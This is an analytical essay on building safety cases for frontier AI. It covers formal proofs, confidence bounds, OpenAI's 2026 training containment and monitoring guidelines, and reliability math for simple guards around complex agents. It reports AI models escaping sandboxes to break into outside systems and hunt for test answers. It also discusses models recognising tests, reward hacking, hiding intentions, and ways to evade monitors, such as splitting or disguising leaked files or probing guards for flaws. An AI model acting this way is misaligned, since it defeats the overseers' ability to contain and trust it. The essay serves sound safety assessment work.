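# Formal proofs and statistical guarantees inside empirical AI safety cases

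## Safety cases, proofs and error bounds: the basic ideas

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes it before a major decision, such as whether to start up a plant. Independent reviewers look for flaws in it, and then a regulator or a board decides. British operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms have used safety cases for decades. More recently, researchers and some AI companies have tried to apply the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

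Most of the evidence about such models comes from tests. Some proposals add narrower, more rigorous evidence, such as a mathematical proof about the software that surrounds a model or a statistical limit on how often a detector errs. Neither makes a safety case by itself, and the value of each depends on the argument that uses it.

### Where safety cases came from

Safety cases go back to a reactor fire at Windscale, in north-west England, in 1957. According to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), the fire led to a 1959 Act of Parliament that introduced nuclear site licences and a duty to produce a safety case. Most accounts date the duty to the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, which consolidated the earlier law. Guidance from ONR, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, still ties the duty to that Act. A site licence holder must produce an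 adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

Other industries followed, mostly after fatal accidents. Offshore oil adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, and the railways did so after the King's Cross fire of 1987, the Clapham rail crash of 1988 and privatisation. The Ministry of Defence wrote them into its procurement standard in 1996. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins et al., 2025) notes that the latest addition is high-rise housing, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. As safety cases spread, regulators moved from prescriptive rules, which tell operators how to build a system, to goal-based regulation, which sets a goal and requires operators to argue that they have met it. Goal-based regulation suits industries whose technology changes faster than the rules.

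Safety cases have spread widely without clear evidence that they improve safety. Sujan and colleagues reviewed six British industries and found no empirical evidence that regulation with safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted them because writing the reasoning down seemed plainly better than leaving it implicit. Aircraft certification does not require a safety case, and civil aviation has an extremely low accident rate. Using safety cases also risks harm. The inquiry into the loss of an RAF Nimrod in Afghanistan in 2006 severely criticised how people had written and checked the aircraft's safety case, and critics have complained of box-ticking since.

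### From one claim to many

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four parts of a safety case: the scope in which it holds, the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, and the evidence for those arguments. A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. Its claim has to be about outcomes, so a record of good practice ("we tested it with the best methods") does not count as a safety case.

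Suppose a company wants to use a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs software by itself for hours at a time. The agent can read the company's files, which it needs for its work, but it must not send the secret ones outside the company.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to adapt the method to advanced AI, sets out six steps that apply here with little change. The company first defines the decision it has to make and the system involved. It then replaces a vague claim ("no catastrophe") with concrete outcomes to rule out, and justifies its assumptions about the setting. Next it splits the system into subsystems, assesses the risk from each one alone, and then examines how they might fail together.

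Clymer and colleagues also sort the possible arguments into four types. A developer can argue that the AI is unable to cause the harm, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. An agent with file access and a network connection is plainly able to send a file, so the company has to lean on controls, with some help from evidence about the agent's behaviour. The case might break down like this:

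- Top claim: over the next three months, the chance that the agent sends secret material out of the company is below 1 in 10,000.
  - The agent seldom attempts to send secret material. Evidence: a test result.
  - Data from the agent's machine can reach only addresses on an approved list. Evidence: a machine-checked proof.
  - If the agent sends secret material to an approved address, a monitor almost always catches it. Evidence: a confidence bound.

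The argument that joins these claims is that a leak requires an attempt, an open route and a miss by the monitor. Safety engineers often draw such a breakdown as a diagram. The best-known format is Goal Structuring Notation, which has boxes for goals, strategies and evidence. The search for objections, which engineers call defeaters, matters more than the diagram. One defeater here is that the agent could copy a secret key into the product it is working on, and the company would then ship the key to its customers. The top claim would then be false even though all three lower claims held.

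The figures in the top claim come from a trial safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). It was drafted for a fictional robotics firm that wants a coding agent to write the software for robots that work beside people. The case covers one version of the model, with its permissions and the controls around it, and requires fresh validation if the version changes. It lists 18 defeaters, most of them unresolved. One is that nobody had derived the 1-in-10,000 target from anything. Another concerns the claim that four properties of the controls are jointly sufficient, which holds only if no single cause can defeat several of them at once.

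Safety engineers from older industries think AI researchers have borrowed too little of the method. Habli and colleagues at the University of York want one argument for the whole system that combines claims about the general-purpose model, any models built for a specific purpose, the wider system and ethics. That fits the coding agent well, since most of what stops the files from getting out is not part of the model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) add that AI safety cases tend to judge a finished model by its tests, whereas an aircraft engine is safe because of design decisions engineers made throughout its development.

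### A test result

To support the claim that the agent seldom attempts a leak, the company hires a red team, people whose job is to make the system fail. They write 200 coding tasks and hide an instruction in each, such as a comment in the code that tells the agent to upload a file of passwords. The agent ignores the instruction in 196 tasks and tries to follow it in the other four.

This is direct evidence that the real agent, in this version and on these tasks, attempted a leak 2% of the time. It does not give the rate in ordinary use, where most tasks contain no trap. A patient attacker may also write better traps than the red team did. Clymer and colleagues say a developer must argue that its red team is competitive with the real adversaries. They also warn that some inputs are too rare to turn up in an evaluation but common enough to turn up in deployment. Barrett and colleagues list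 as an open problem that a model could recognise an evaluation and adjust its behaviour.

### A proof, and what it is about

The second claim, about the approved addresses, concerns a gateway that the company puts between the agent's machine and the network. The gateway is much simpler than the agent. It is a reference monitor, a component that every action must pass through and that allows or blocks the action according to a set of rules called a policy, here the list of approved addresses. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, which reproduces a US government security control, gives the classic requirements: a reference monitor must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough for thorough analysis and testing. The small size makes a proof realistic. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large neural networks, but a gateway may be a few thousand lines of ordinary code.

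A proof needs a specification, which states exactly, in logic or code, the property to prove or enforce. For the gateway, the specification could be that every message it forwards has a destination on the approved list. Engineers write the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. The result is a formal guarantee that covers all possible messages, which no number of tests can do.

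But the specification does not mention secrets. If the list includes a public code-hosting site where the company publishes some of its work, the agent can post a secret file there and the theorem still holds. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), on security software that AI agents wrote and proved, describes this risk as "a correct proof of a wrong specification" and proposes human review as the defence.

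The other limit is that a proof is always about a model of the system. Someone has to write logical premises describing how physical parts such as processors and network cables behave, and the theorem is about that description. The proof does not establish that the real system behaves as described, which remains a modelling assumption. A more detailed description covers more of the system but still leaves some of it out.

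According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a proof shows that an implementation *P* meets requirements *R* in every situation that an environment model *M* allows. The company wants *P* to do what its people intend, *I*, in the real world, *W*. The paper calls the difference between *R* and *I* the requirement gap, and the difference between *M* and *W* the model gap. Testing leaves a third gap, because a program can pass every test and still violate *R* in an untested situation. A sound proof closes this third gap but not the other two. The paper allows exceptions for tightly bounded problems. If people only want an 8-bit adder to give the right sum for every pair of inputs, a proof can show that it does what they want, though the proof wouldn't cover the adder's timing or heat tolerance.

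The model gap has caught out careful people. Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*, reports a machine-checked proof that a small JavaScript engine never crashes, whatever program a user gives it. The engine translates JavaScript into machine code as it runs. Two bugs survived the first version of the proof:

- The model left out the processor's instruction cache. A real chip can go on running stale instructions after the engine has written new ones, and the engine did not check whether its request to clear the cache had succeeded.
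- The model assumed that the operating system places all memory below a certain address. Some systems go higher, and there the engine would have cut off part of the address and read or written the wrong memory.

Testing had missed both. Ebner asked an AI agent built on a different model to look for unrealistic assumptions, and it found the two weak places in minutes. Once the description was accurate, the proof failed, and the failures showed which code had to change. So the proof was useful, but only after a review of its assumptions.

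A proof assumes, among other things, that its trusted computing base works correctly. This base is all the hardware and software the guarantee depends on, and NIST, the US standards agency, also includes firmware in its glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)*. For the gateway, it includes the processor, the operating system and the program that checks the proof. It may also include the compiler, which turns source code into the machine code that runs. The proofs in *The Prover Is the Judge* are about source code, so a compiler error could invalidate their guarantees for the running program. Ebner proved his theorem about the machine code itself, so he did not have to trust the compiler. His proof took about 485,000 lines of Lean for 6,500 lines of C, and AI agents wrote nearly all of it in four weeks. If proofs are becoming this easy to produce, their assumptions deserve a larger share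 of the scrutiny.

For the coding agent, the worrying assumption is that every message passes through the gateway. Krentsel and colleagues describe two failures of assumed isolation that came to light in July 2026. In one, an OpenAI model under evaluation exploited an unknown flaw in the proxy through which its sandbox fetched software packages. It reached the internet and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to its test. In the other, Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet through a partner's misconfigured environment in three of 141,006 evaluation runs, although their prompts said they had no access. A theorem that assumed isolation would still have been true in both cases, but it would have given no protection because the assumption was false.

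### A confidence bound

The agent could still send secret material to an approved address. The company therefore uses a monitor, perhaps another AI model, to check each outgoing message and flag suspicious ones. The monitor's miss rate is the share of harmful messages that it fails to flag, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags. Flagging more messages tends to lower the miss rate but raise the false-alarm rate. A monitor that flags everything has a miss rate of zero but is useless, because the staff would have to read every message. Even at a false-alarm rate of 2%, an agent that sends 5,000 harmless messages a day would give them 100 false alarms to read each day.

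To measure the miss rate, the company runs the monitor on 300 messages that contain secret material. The monitor flags all 300, so the observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate were 1%, the monitor would still flag all 300 about one time in 20, and at any higher rate it would do so less often. The company can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. This is a confidence bound, a limit on an unknown rate computed from test results by a method that is wrong at most a stated share of the time, here 5%.

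Unlike the raw result, the bound covers messages outside the sample, but only if future messages resemble the 300, as they would if both were random samples from the same source. An agent that compresses a file first, or spreads it over 50 innocent-looking messages, breaks that condition, and the 1% figure no longer applies. That figure is also 100 times higher than 1 in 10,000. To show a miss rate that low by the same method, the company would need to test about 30,000 harmful examples without a miss.

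Multiplying the agent's 2% by the monitor's 1% gives a much smaller number, which is valid only if the monitor is no worse on the messages the agent actually tries to leak. There is good reason to doubt this, because a planted instruction that makes the agent upload a file can also tell the agent to disguise it.

### Two research programmes

The provable-safety agenda is a research programme whose advocates want AI systems deployed only with quantitative or formal proof of safety. They argue that nothing weaker gives enough assurance for very capable systems. In 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) observed that most frontier developers did not use such approaches and that it was unclear whether these methods could scale to frontier models.

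Empiricist safety researchers judge AI systems mainly by experiments, evaluations and red-teaming. They can study a model as it is, without first describing it in logic, but their findings cover only the situations someone thought to test. The two camps disagree about how much assurance is needed and whether proof can supply it, though AISI expects AI safety cases to combine empirical, conceptual and mathematical arguments.

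## A mostly empirical safety case: OpenAI's 2026 guidelines for frontier training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the safety documents a developer should prepare before starting or continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that score well. Frontier models make many of those attempts with real tools, for instance by running code, so they can do damage long before release. The safety case therefore covers a training run, during which the model keeps changing.

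OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star we are building towards". It attributes the difficulty of "making them as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power" to "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". Engineers know most of a reactor's physics before they build it, whereas a developer finds out what a new model can do by training it. So the guidelines describe a step towards a safety case, and nearly all their evidence is empirical. 卜's part-by-part account for the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, mentions no proof or confidence bound.

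The guidelines followed a summer in which models at OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from environments that were supposed to be closed. OpenAI responded with two pauses. It reported the first, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence about the model's behaviour from smaller runs. OpenAI published the guidelines during the second pause. That pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the company's safeguards.

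### Alignment training

For alignment, which here means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, OpenAI asks training teams to check their data with automated tools and by hand, and to adjust the graders that score the model's attempts. AI agents look for faulty tasks that allow reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without doing the work. Teams also track whether the model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour.

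All of this is good practice, but Buhl and colleagues would not accept it as a safety case, because it is not yet a claim about outcomes. For outcomes, OpenAI relies on measurement, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, which stress-test the model's alignment.

The results do not yet support a strong claim. In August OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). According to 日本時事新聞, the company wrote in November that the current state of research did not allow it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. During training it relies on containment and monitoring instead.

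### Containment

The guidelines call for several layers of protection around both the sandbox (the restricted environment in which a model runs code) and the research computers that host it. They also call for continual red-teaming and for tamper-proof records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use. The records do not themselves restrain an agent, but investigators need them when containment fails.

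OpenAI described its new arrangement on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Frontier training now runs offline, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits the model's permissions. A virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, separates the training job from the physical machine it runs on. A network and cloud boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet.

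The case for this arrangement rests partly on its design. OpenAI said in August that it had designed its network controls so that one compromised job or service would not be enough to reach the internet. That works only if the barriers fail independently. Barrett and colleagues listed the same weak point as a defeater in their trial case. If two barriers depend on the same login system, one stolen password may open both. OpenAI has done some work on this. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and after the September pause it added blocks in two independent layers.

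The rest of the evidence comes from attacks. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break the barriers, and it reports findings including escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were meant to be isolated. Engineers can close the holes these attacks reveal, but the number found puts no limit on the number left. Clymer and colleagues want a red team that can compete with the real adversary, and OpenAI's best models are the obvious candidates. But a frontier run is meant to produce a model stronger than those, and it may find routes that they missed.

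日本時事新聞 mentions no proof about any of the three barriers. The network boundary serves much the same purpose as the gateway in the coding-agent example, but OpenAI supports it with design reasoning and red-teaming instead of the theorem used there.

A safety case also can't rely on containment once OpenAI's own staff begin to use a model in their daily work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During internal deployment, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, so OpenAI requires a new review and further tests. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting round a security restriction. Others replay records of work in Codex, the company's coding tool, to measure how the new model tends to behave.

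### Monitoring

OpenAI asks for monitors with high recall, which means a low miss rate on the known kinds of misbehaviour. It reports no required figure, so it is hard to say when a monitor would fail the requirement.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), from 29 October, sets out four automated layers with people behind them:

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activity.
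- Layer 1 is an AI model that reviews what the probes flag.
- Layer 2 is an agent that investigates.
- Layer 3 is a further automated investigation, after which people respond.

The probes need little enough computing power to run on every token, the small piece of text a model produces at each step. In August OpenAI said that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

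Such a cascade is good at reducing false alarms, because each layer can reject cases that the one before flagged by mistake. But it increases misses, because each layer can also wrongly dismiss harmful cases. If only flagged cases move up, the more capable reviewers never see what the probes overlook. Suppose the probes miss 5% of harmful cases and each of the three later layers wrongly dismisses 2% of those it sees. The whole system then misses almost 11%. The safety case therefore needs a miss rate for all the layers together, not just a good result for the investigating agent.

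OpenAI evaluates the system with tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming. All three methods are empirical, and each has different limitations. Recorded incidents are ones that somebody noticed, so they may be easier to catch than the rest. Simulated attacks cover only what their writers thought of. Audits examine real traffic, but serious misbehaviour may be so rare that a sample contains none.

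OpenAI's August post gives figures for cost and response times, but no miss rate or false-alarm rate. 日本時事新聞 gives the timings from one real case. On 20 September, when a model in training gained limited internet access, the monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began to look into it three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. This shows that the monitors can catch a real incident, but one case cannot support a miss rate, because nobody counts the incidents that went unnoticed.

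Part of the monitoring also depends on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, showing that this text does not always reflect what drives the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models learn to hide their intentions. This is an argument from training design for the assumption that the written reasoning reflects the model's intentions. OpenAI adds some test evidence by measuring, during training and before release, how easy each model is to monitor.

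### Pauses, dissent and vetoes

Under the August procedure, OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something worrying. If the monitors found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. Under the September guidelines, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

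Pausing when alerts go unanswered is a sensible rule, but it covers a narrow failure. It would not have helped in the September incident, because somebody responded quickly and the delay came afterwards, while people were working out what had happened. OpenAI's November arrangements address that delay more directly. If the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system now stops the job and pages the security team.

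The company has also built a central switch called Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The switch acts on the service that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The delay exists because the service stores recent answers about whether a job may continue and can briefly keep using them. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay. For frontier research jobs, model output also stops if Control Room fails. OpenAI supports these claims about the software's behavior by describing its design.

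The human checks begin once the training team has finished its safety case. Another member of staff looks for holes in the case, estimates the risk independently, and sets out both in a written dissent, to which the training team must reply. Safety engineers recommend this kind of search for defeaters, and here a named person is responsible for it. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run.

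Other rules help enforce these checks. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that a run's leaders are held accountable in their performance reviews for its safety case and any incident response. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI is to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run. After a serious incident, researchers look for the cause by changing parts of the training or running the model again from the same point, and the company publishes the findings. Researchers must also trace where else the company used the misaligned model, for example to generate data or grade other models.

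All of this rests on an argument about incentives, which depends on people being willing to object. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to its oversight bodies. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's safety-case programme. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), says that the dismissals, and the way the company talked about them, left former colleagues afraid to speak. This account is disputed, and the letter acknowledges that other versions are circulating. If even part of it is right, a dissent report with no serious objections becomes weaker evidence that none exist. Everyone with a veto also works for the company that wants the run to go ahead, whereas a British nuclear operator has to satisfy an outside regulator. The safety committee on the OpenAI Foundation's board is somewhat independent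 of the company, but less so than an outside regulator would be.

### Testing a model in a weakened sandbox

Axios reported that when OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevent the sort of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. A developer could test such a claim by weakening a sandbox and counting how often a model uses credentials or files from outside it. In an invented example, a new model does so in 30 of 1,000 scenarios and its predecessor in 400.

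A safety case needs both OpenAI's red-teaming, which measures how strong the containment is, and a test like this one, which measures how often a model exploits a gap when there is one. A rate of 3% would still be too high to do without containment, because a model that met 100 gaps like those in the test would exploit about three of them.

The reliability of such rates depends on the number of scenarios behind them. With 1,000 scenarios, the developer could state with 95% confidence that the new model's true rate on scenarios of that kind was below about 4.1%. The fall from 40% would be clear even with 100 scenarios for each model. But if a second new model used the gap in 33 of the 1,000 scenarios, the difference from the first model's 30 could easily be due to chance, and the developer would have little reason to rank the two. A larger sample would make it easier to compare them, but it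 would not help if a model recognised the test.

### Where a proof or a bound could help

Several of these claims are narrow enough for more rigorous support:

| Claim | Possible support | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| The network boundary forwards nothing to the internet | Proof about the filtering software | Routes around the filter, faulty hardware |
| A job can use only the permissions on its list | Proof about the sandbox's access checks | Whether the list is too generous |
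| Model output stops within 35 seconds of an order | Proof about the permission check and its stored answers | Whether anyone gives the order, and what happens to programs the agent has already started |
| An unanswered alert pauses the run | Proof about the timer and the pause mechanism | Whether the monitors raise the alert, and how well people respond |
| The monitors miss few cases of known misbehaviour | Confidence bound on the miss rate of all layers together | New kinds of misbehaviour, disguised attempts |
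| The model seldom uses a gap in its sandbox | Confidence bound on the rate in a set of scenarios | Ordinary use, recognition of tests |

The first four claims concern ordinary software, like the gateway. The stop switch looks like an especially good candidate because its specification would fit in a sentence and engineers already know where the 35 seconds come from.

The bound on the monitors' miss rate would probably be more useful, but it is harder to get. Suppose auditors examine 10,000 randomly chosen records that the monitors did not flag, and find nothing wrong. If the auditors are reliable, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3 in 10,000 unflagged records contain misbehaviour. The miss rate, which is the share of records containing misbehaviour that the monitors fail to flag, could still be high. If only one record in 100,000 contains misbehaviour, monitors that miss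 every case would probably pass the same audit. To bound the miss rate, the company needs many harmful examples, and since real ones are scarce, it has to make most of them. The bound then holds for misbehaviour that resembles those examples.

For the claim about alignment training, a bound can cover particular behaviours in particular tests, but nobody has a specification of "behaves as intended" that a proof could use. The list of known misbehaviours may be incomplete, and sampling from it can't show what is missing. The dissent and the vetoes depend on a few people's judgement in a small number of decisions, too few for useful statistics even if everyone agreed which were right. Before each run, somebody has to forecast how capable the new model will become, because its containment has been tested only with weaker models.

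## Combining a measured failure rate with a component believed perfect

A safety case that contains both a test result and a proof needs a way to combine them. Supporting a claim of a small failure rate by testing alone takes a great deal of testing.

The bound on the monitor's miss rate after 300 clean tests is one case of a general formula. If a system fails each independent trial with probability *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which for small *p* is close to 3/*n*. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. To claim a rate below 1 in a million, it needs about 3 million, and more if any trial fails.

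If each trial is an hour-long coding task, 3 million trials take about 340 years of agent time. A company could run thousands in parallel, but it would also need to judge every one correctly. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, think tests can give strong evidence for failure rates down to about 1 in 10,000. Even that requires testers to select cases with the same probabilities as in real use and to recognise failures.

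### Why two fallible channels do not multiply

Engineers of older systems ran into this limit decades ago and turned to redundancy. The Sizewell B nuclear plant in England has two protection systems, or channels, and either can shut the reactor down. The primary channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. Its target was to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor has to be shut down. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

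If two channels each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, they will usually fail together more often than the 1 in a million given by multiplying their rates, because both tend to fail on the harder demands. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each channel independently fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each channel still fails on 1 demand in 1,000, but both fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of demands, which is 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the product of their rates.

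In general, the chance that both channels fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities plus a covariance term, which measures how far the demands that are hard for one channel are also hard for the other. Littlewood and Rushby note that this term is typically unknown and hard to estimate. In experiments where separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs failed together more often than independence would predict.

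People multiply the two channels' failure probabilities anyway. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, describe a real licensing discussion in which engineers multiplied 1 in 10,000 by 1 in 100 to claim 1 in a million. The engineers argued that both figures were pessimistic enough to cover any modest dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that the engineers had not shown that their pessimism about each channel outweighed their optimism about the channels' joint behaviour.

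They instead ask the assessor for the probability that the channels fail together no more often than independent ones would. If one channel fails on 1 in 10,000 demands and the other on 1 in 1,000, an assessor with a 10% doubt about their independence needs 43,667 demands without a system failure to support a system failure rate of 1 in a million. With a 1% doubt, the assessor needs 1,055, about a fortieth as many.

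The same problem affects machine learning. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a set of safety-argument templates for Britain's defence laboratory, give the example of two cameras whose software each detects 85% of objects. The chance that both miss a vehicle is about 2%, but only if they fail independently, which needs its own evidence. They add that the figure will depend on conditions such as the weather. Fog can cause both cameras to miss the same vehicle. This problem is probably worse for two AI monitors built on the same base model.

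### The "possibly perfect" channel

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking whether the second channel can fail at all, rather than how often it fails.

Channel A is complex and certainly has faults, so the assessor estimates pA, its probability of failing on a demand. Channel B is so simple, and so heavily analysed, that it may be perfect. Perfect here means that it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it ran. Since the analysis may be wrong, the assessor also gives a probability pB that B is imperfect. The proof then has four steps:

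1. The system can fail only if A fails on this demand and B is imperfect. In every other case, one of the two channels works.
2. Assume the worst about B: if it is imperfect, it fails every time A does. The chance of a system failure is then at most P(A fails and B is imperfect).
3. By the definition of conditional probability, this equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
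4. The existence of a flaw somewhere in B says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The first factor is therefore just pA.

The system's probability of failure on a demand is thus at most pA × pB.

Hard demands no longer invalidate the multiplication, because whether B is perfect doesn't depend on the demand. If A fails, the demand was probably hard, but that doesn't make B more likely to have been built with a flaw. With two fallible channels, the second event would be B failing on the same demand, which a hard demand does make more likely, so step 4 can't be used.

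A machine-checked proof of B is evidence for a small pB, but it does not make pB zero, since the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby regard values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 as credible. A finished program either has a flaw or does not, so to make sense of pB as a probability, they suggest thinking of B as a random draw from all the programs the same development process could have produced. Nobody can observe that collection, so in practice pB is an expert's degree of belief.

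If pA is 0.001 and pB is 0.01, the bound is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. A developer would need about 300,000 clean trials of the whole system to support that figure by testing. With the bound, the developer needs about 3,000 clean trials of A and good grounds for being 99% sure that B is perfect.

Littlewood and Rushby add a term, C, to such a figure for the probability that both channels share a fault, for example because their designers misunderstood the same requirement. They suggest 1 in 100,000 for C, which is also the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause faults. This brings the total to about 2 in 100,000. If better evidence brought pA and pB down to 1 in 10,000 each, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but C would keep the total just above 1 in 100,000.

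### A simple guard around a complex component

Either channel can put a reactor into a safe state, but many systems have to keep working. For these, engineers use a different design, often called runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor watches the complex component that does the job and steps in when something goes wrong. Some pacemakers have a hardware safety core behind more complex firmware. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest guards for self-driving vehicles, such as a speed limit that applies when the vision system fails to detect a traffic light where the map shows one. The gateway around the coding agent is another example.

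For this design, Littlewood and Rushby replace the failure probability per demand with a failure rate over time. The rate of undetected failures is at most the failure rate of the complex component times the probability that the monitor is imperfect, plus a term for parts that the two share, such as sensors. Even a monitor with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect lowers this bound to about a thousandth of the complex component's failure rate, as long as the shared parts are reliable enough to add little to it.

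A monitor also adds the risk that it will intervene when nothing is wrong. The complex component can't cause this kind of failure, so its reliability doesn't reduce the risk. The rate of needless interventions is at most the rate at which a flawed monitor would make them, times the probability that the monitor is flawed in this way, plus another term for shared parts. Littlewood and Rushby say that if a needless intervention is dangerous, the probability of such a flaw may have to be as low as 1 in a million. Failure-free testing of the monitor can relax that requirement to about 1 in 1,000.

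A proof about misses does not cover needless interventions. The specification for the coding agent's gateway restricts only what the gateway forwards, so a gateway that forwards nothing satisfies it. If the gateway cut the agent off halfway through a change to a live database, the theorem would still be true, but the database might be unusable.

Two aircraft incidents show how these errors arise. In 1997 an American Airlines Airbus A300 went into a series of stalls. An onboard monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible, and so as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, which blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

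In 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A computer that should have moved the fuel had a fault and could not send its commands. A separate device could have warned of the low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. This rule made the monitor depend on the system it was meant to check. A company that let an agent explain away its gateway's alerts would make much the same mistake.

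The A300's monitor did what its specification required, so proving it correct would not have helped. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a claim of perfection should cover only whether the monitor checks its property correctly. That property matches the real danger better in some cases than in others, so the mismatch needs its own failure rate. The coding agent's gateway checks a property that doesn't cover leaks through an approved site, so there is no small pB to multiply by for those leaks.

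### When the complex component looks for the flaw

The theorem depends on step 4, which assumes that A is equally likely to fail whether or not B has a flaw. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, defend a very similar assumption. They imagine building B and then running a randomly chosen demand on A, and they see no reason why the first should influence the second. That seems right for reactor software, which cannot detect whether its backup works.

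An AI agent may have a way past a component believed perfect. The OpenAI model's escape through its proxy in July 2026 depended on a flaw in its guard.

Littlewood and Rushby do not consider a channel that acts strategically, so the effect of one on the bound is an inference from the theorem. Without step 4, the bound is the one from step 3, P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × pB. If the agent probes its sandbox, always finds a hole when one exists, and then attempts a leak, the first factor is 1 and the bound is pB. In the worked example, the bound rises from 0.00001 to 0.01.

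The company can't detect this from the measured rate of 0.001 if it happened to test the agent in a sandbox without a flaw, or if the agent recognised the tests and behaved. But if 0.001 is A's failure rate over all the versions of B that the company might have built, the bound can't exceed 0.001, because the system fails only if A does.

| How A's failures relate to flaws in B | Chance that A fails if B is flawed | Bound on system failure |
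|---|---|---|
| No relation, as in the theorem | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| A fails only when B is flawed, and 0.001 is its true overall rate | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| A always fails when B is flawed, and the tests missed this | 1 | 0.01 |

A strategic agent also removes the theorem's safety margin. For ordinary software, step 2 is very pessimistic, because a real flaw in B would affect only a few demands, and A would rarely fail on the same ones. But step 2 is roughly true for an agent that acts only after it has found the flaw.

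A developer can still use the inequality at step 3 by measuring how often the agent misbehaves when its guard has a flaw. The weakened-sandbox test described earlier measures this. Its invented result put the model's true rate below about 4.1% with 95% confidence. Multiplying that bound by a pB of 0.01 gives roughly 0.0004. This is 40 times higher than the theorem's figure, but it does not require the agent to be indifferent to the flaw. It holds only if the planted gaps resemble real ones and the agent treats the test like real work.

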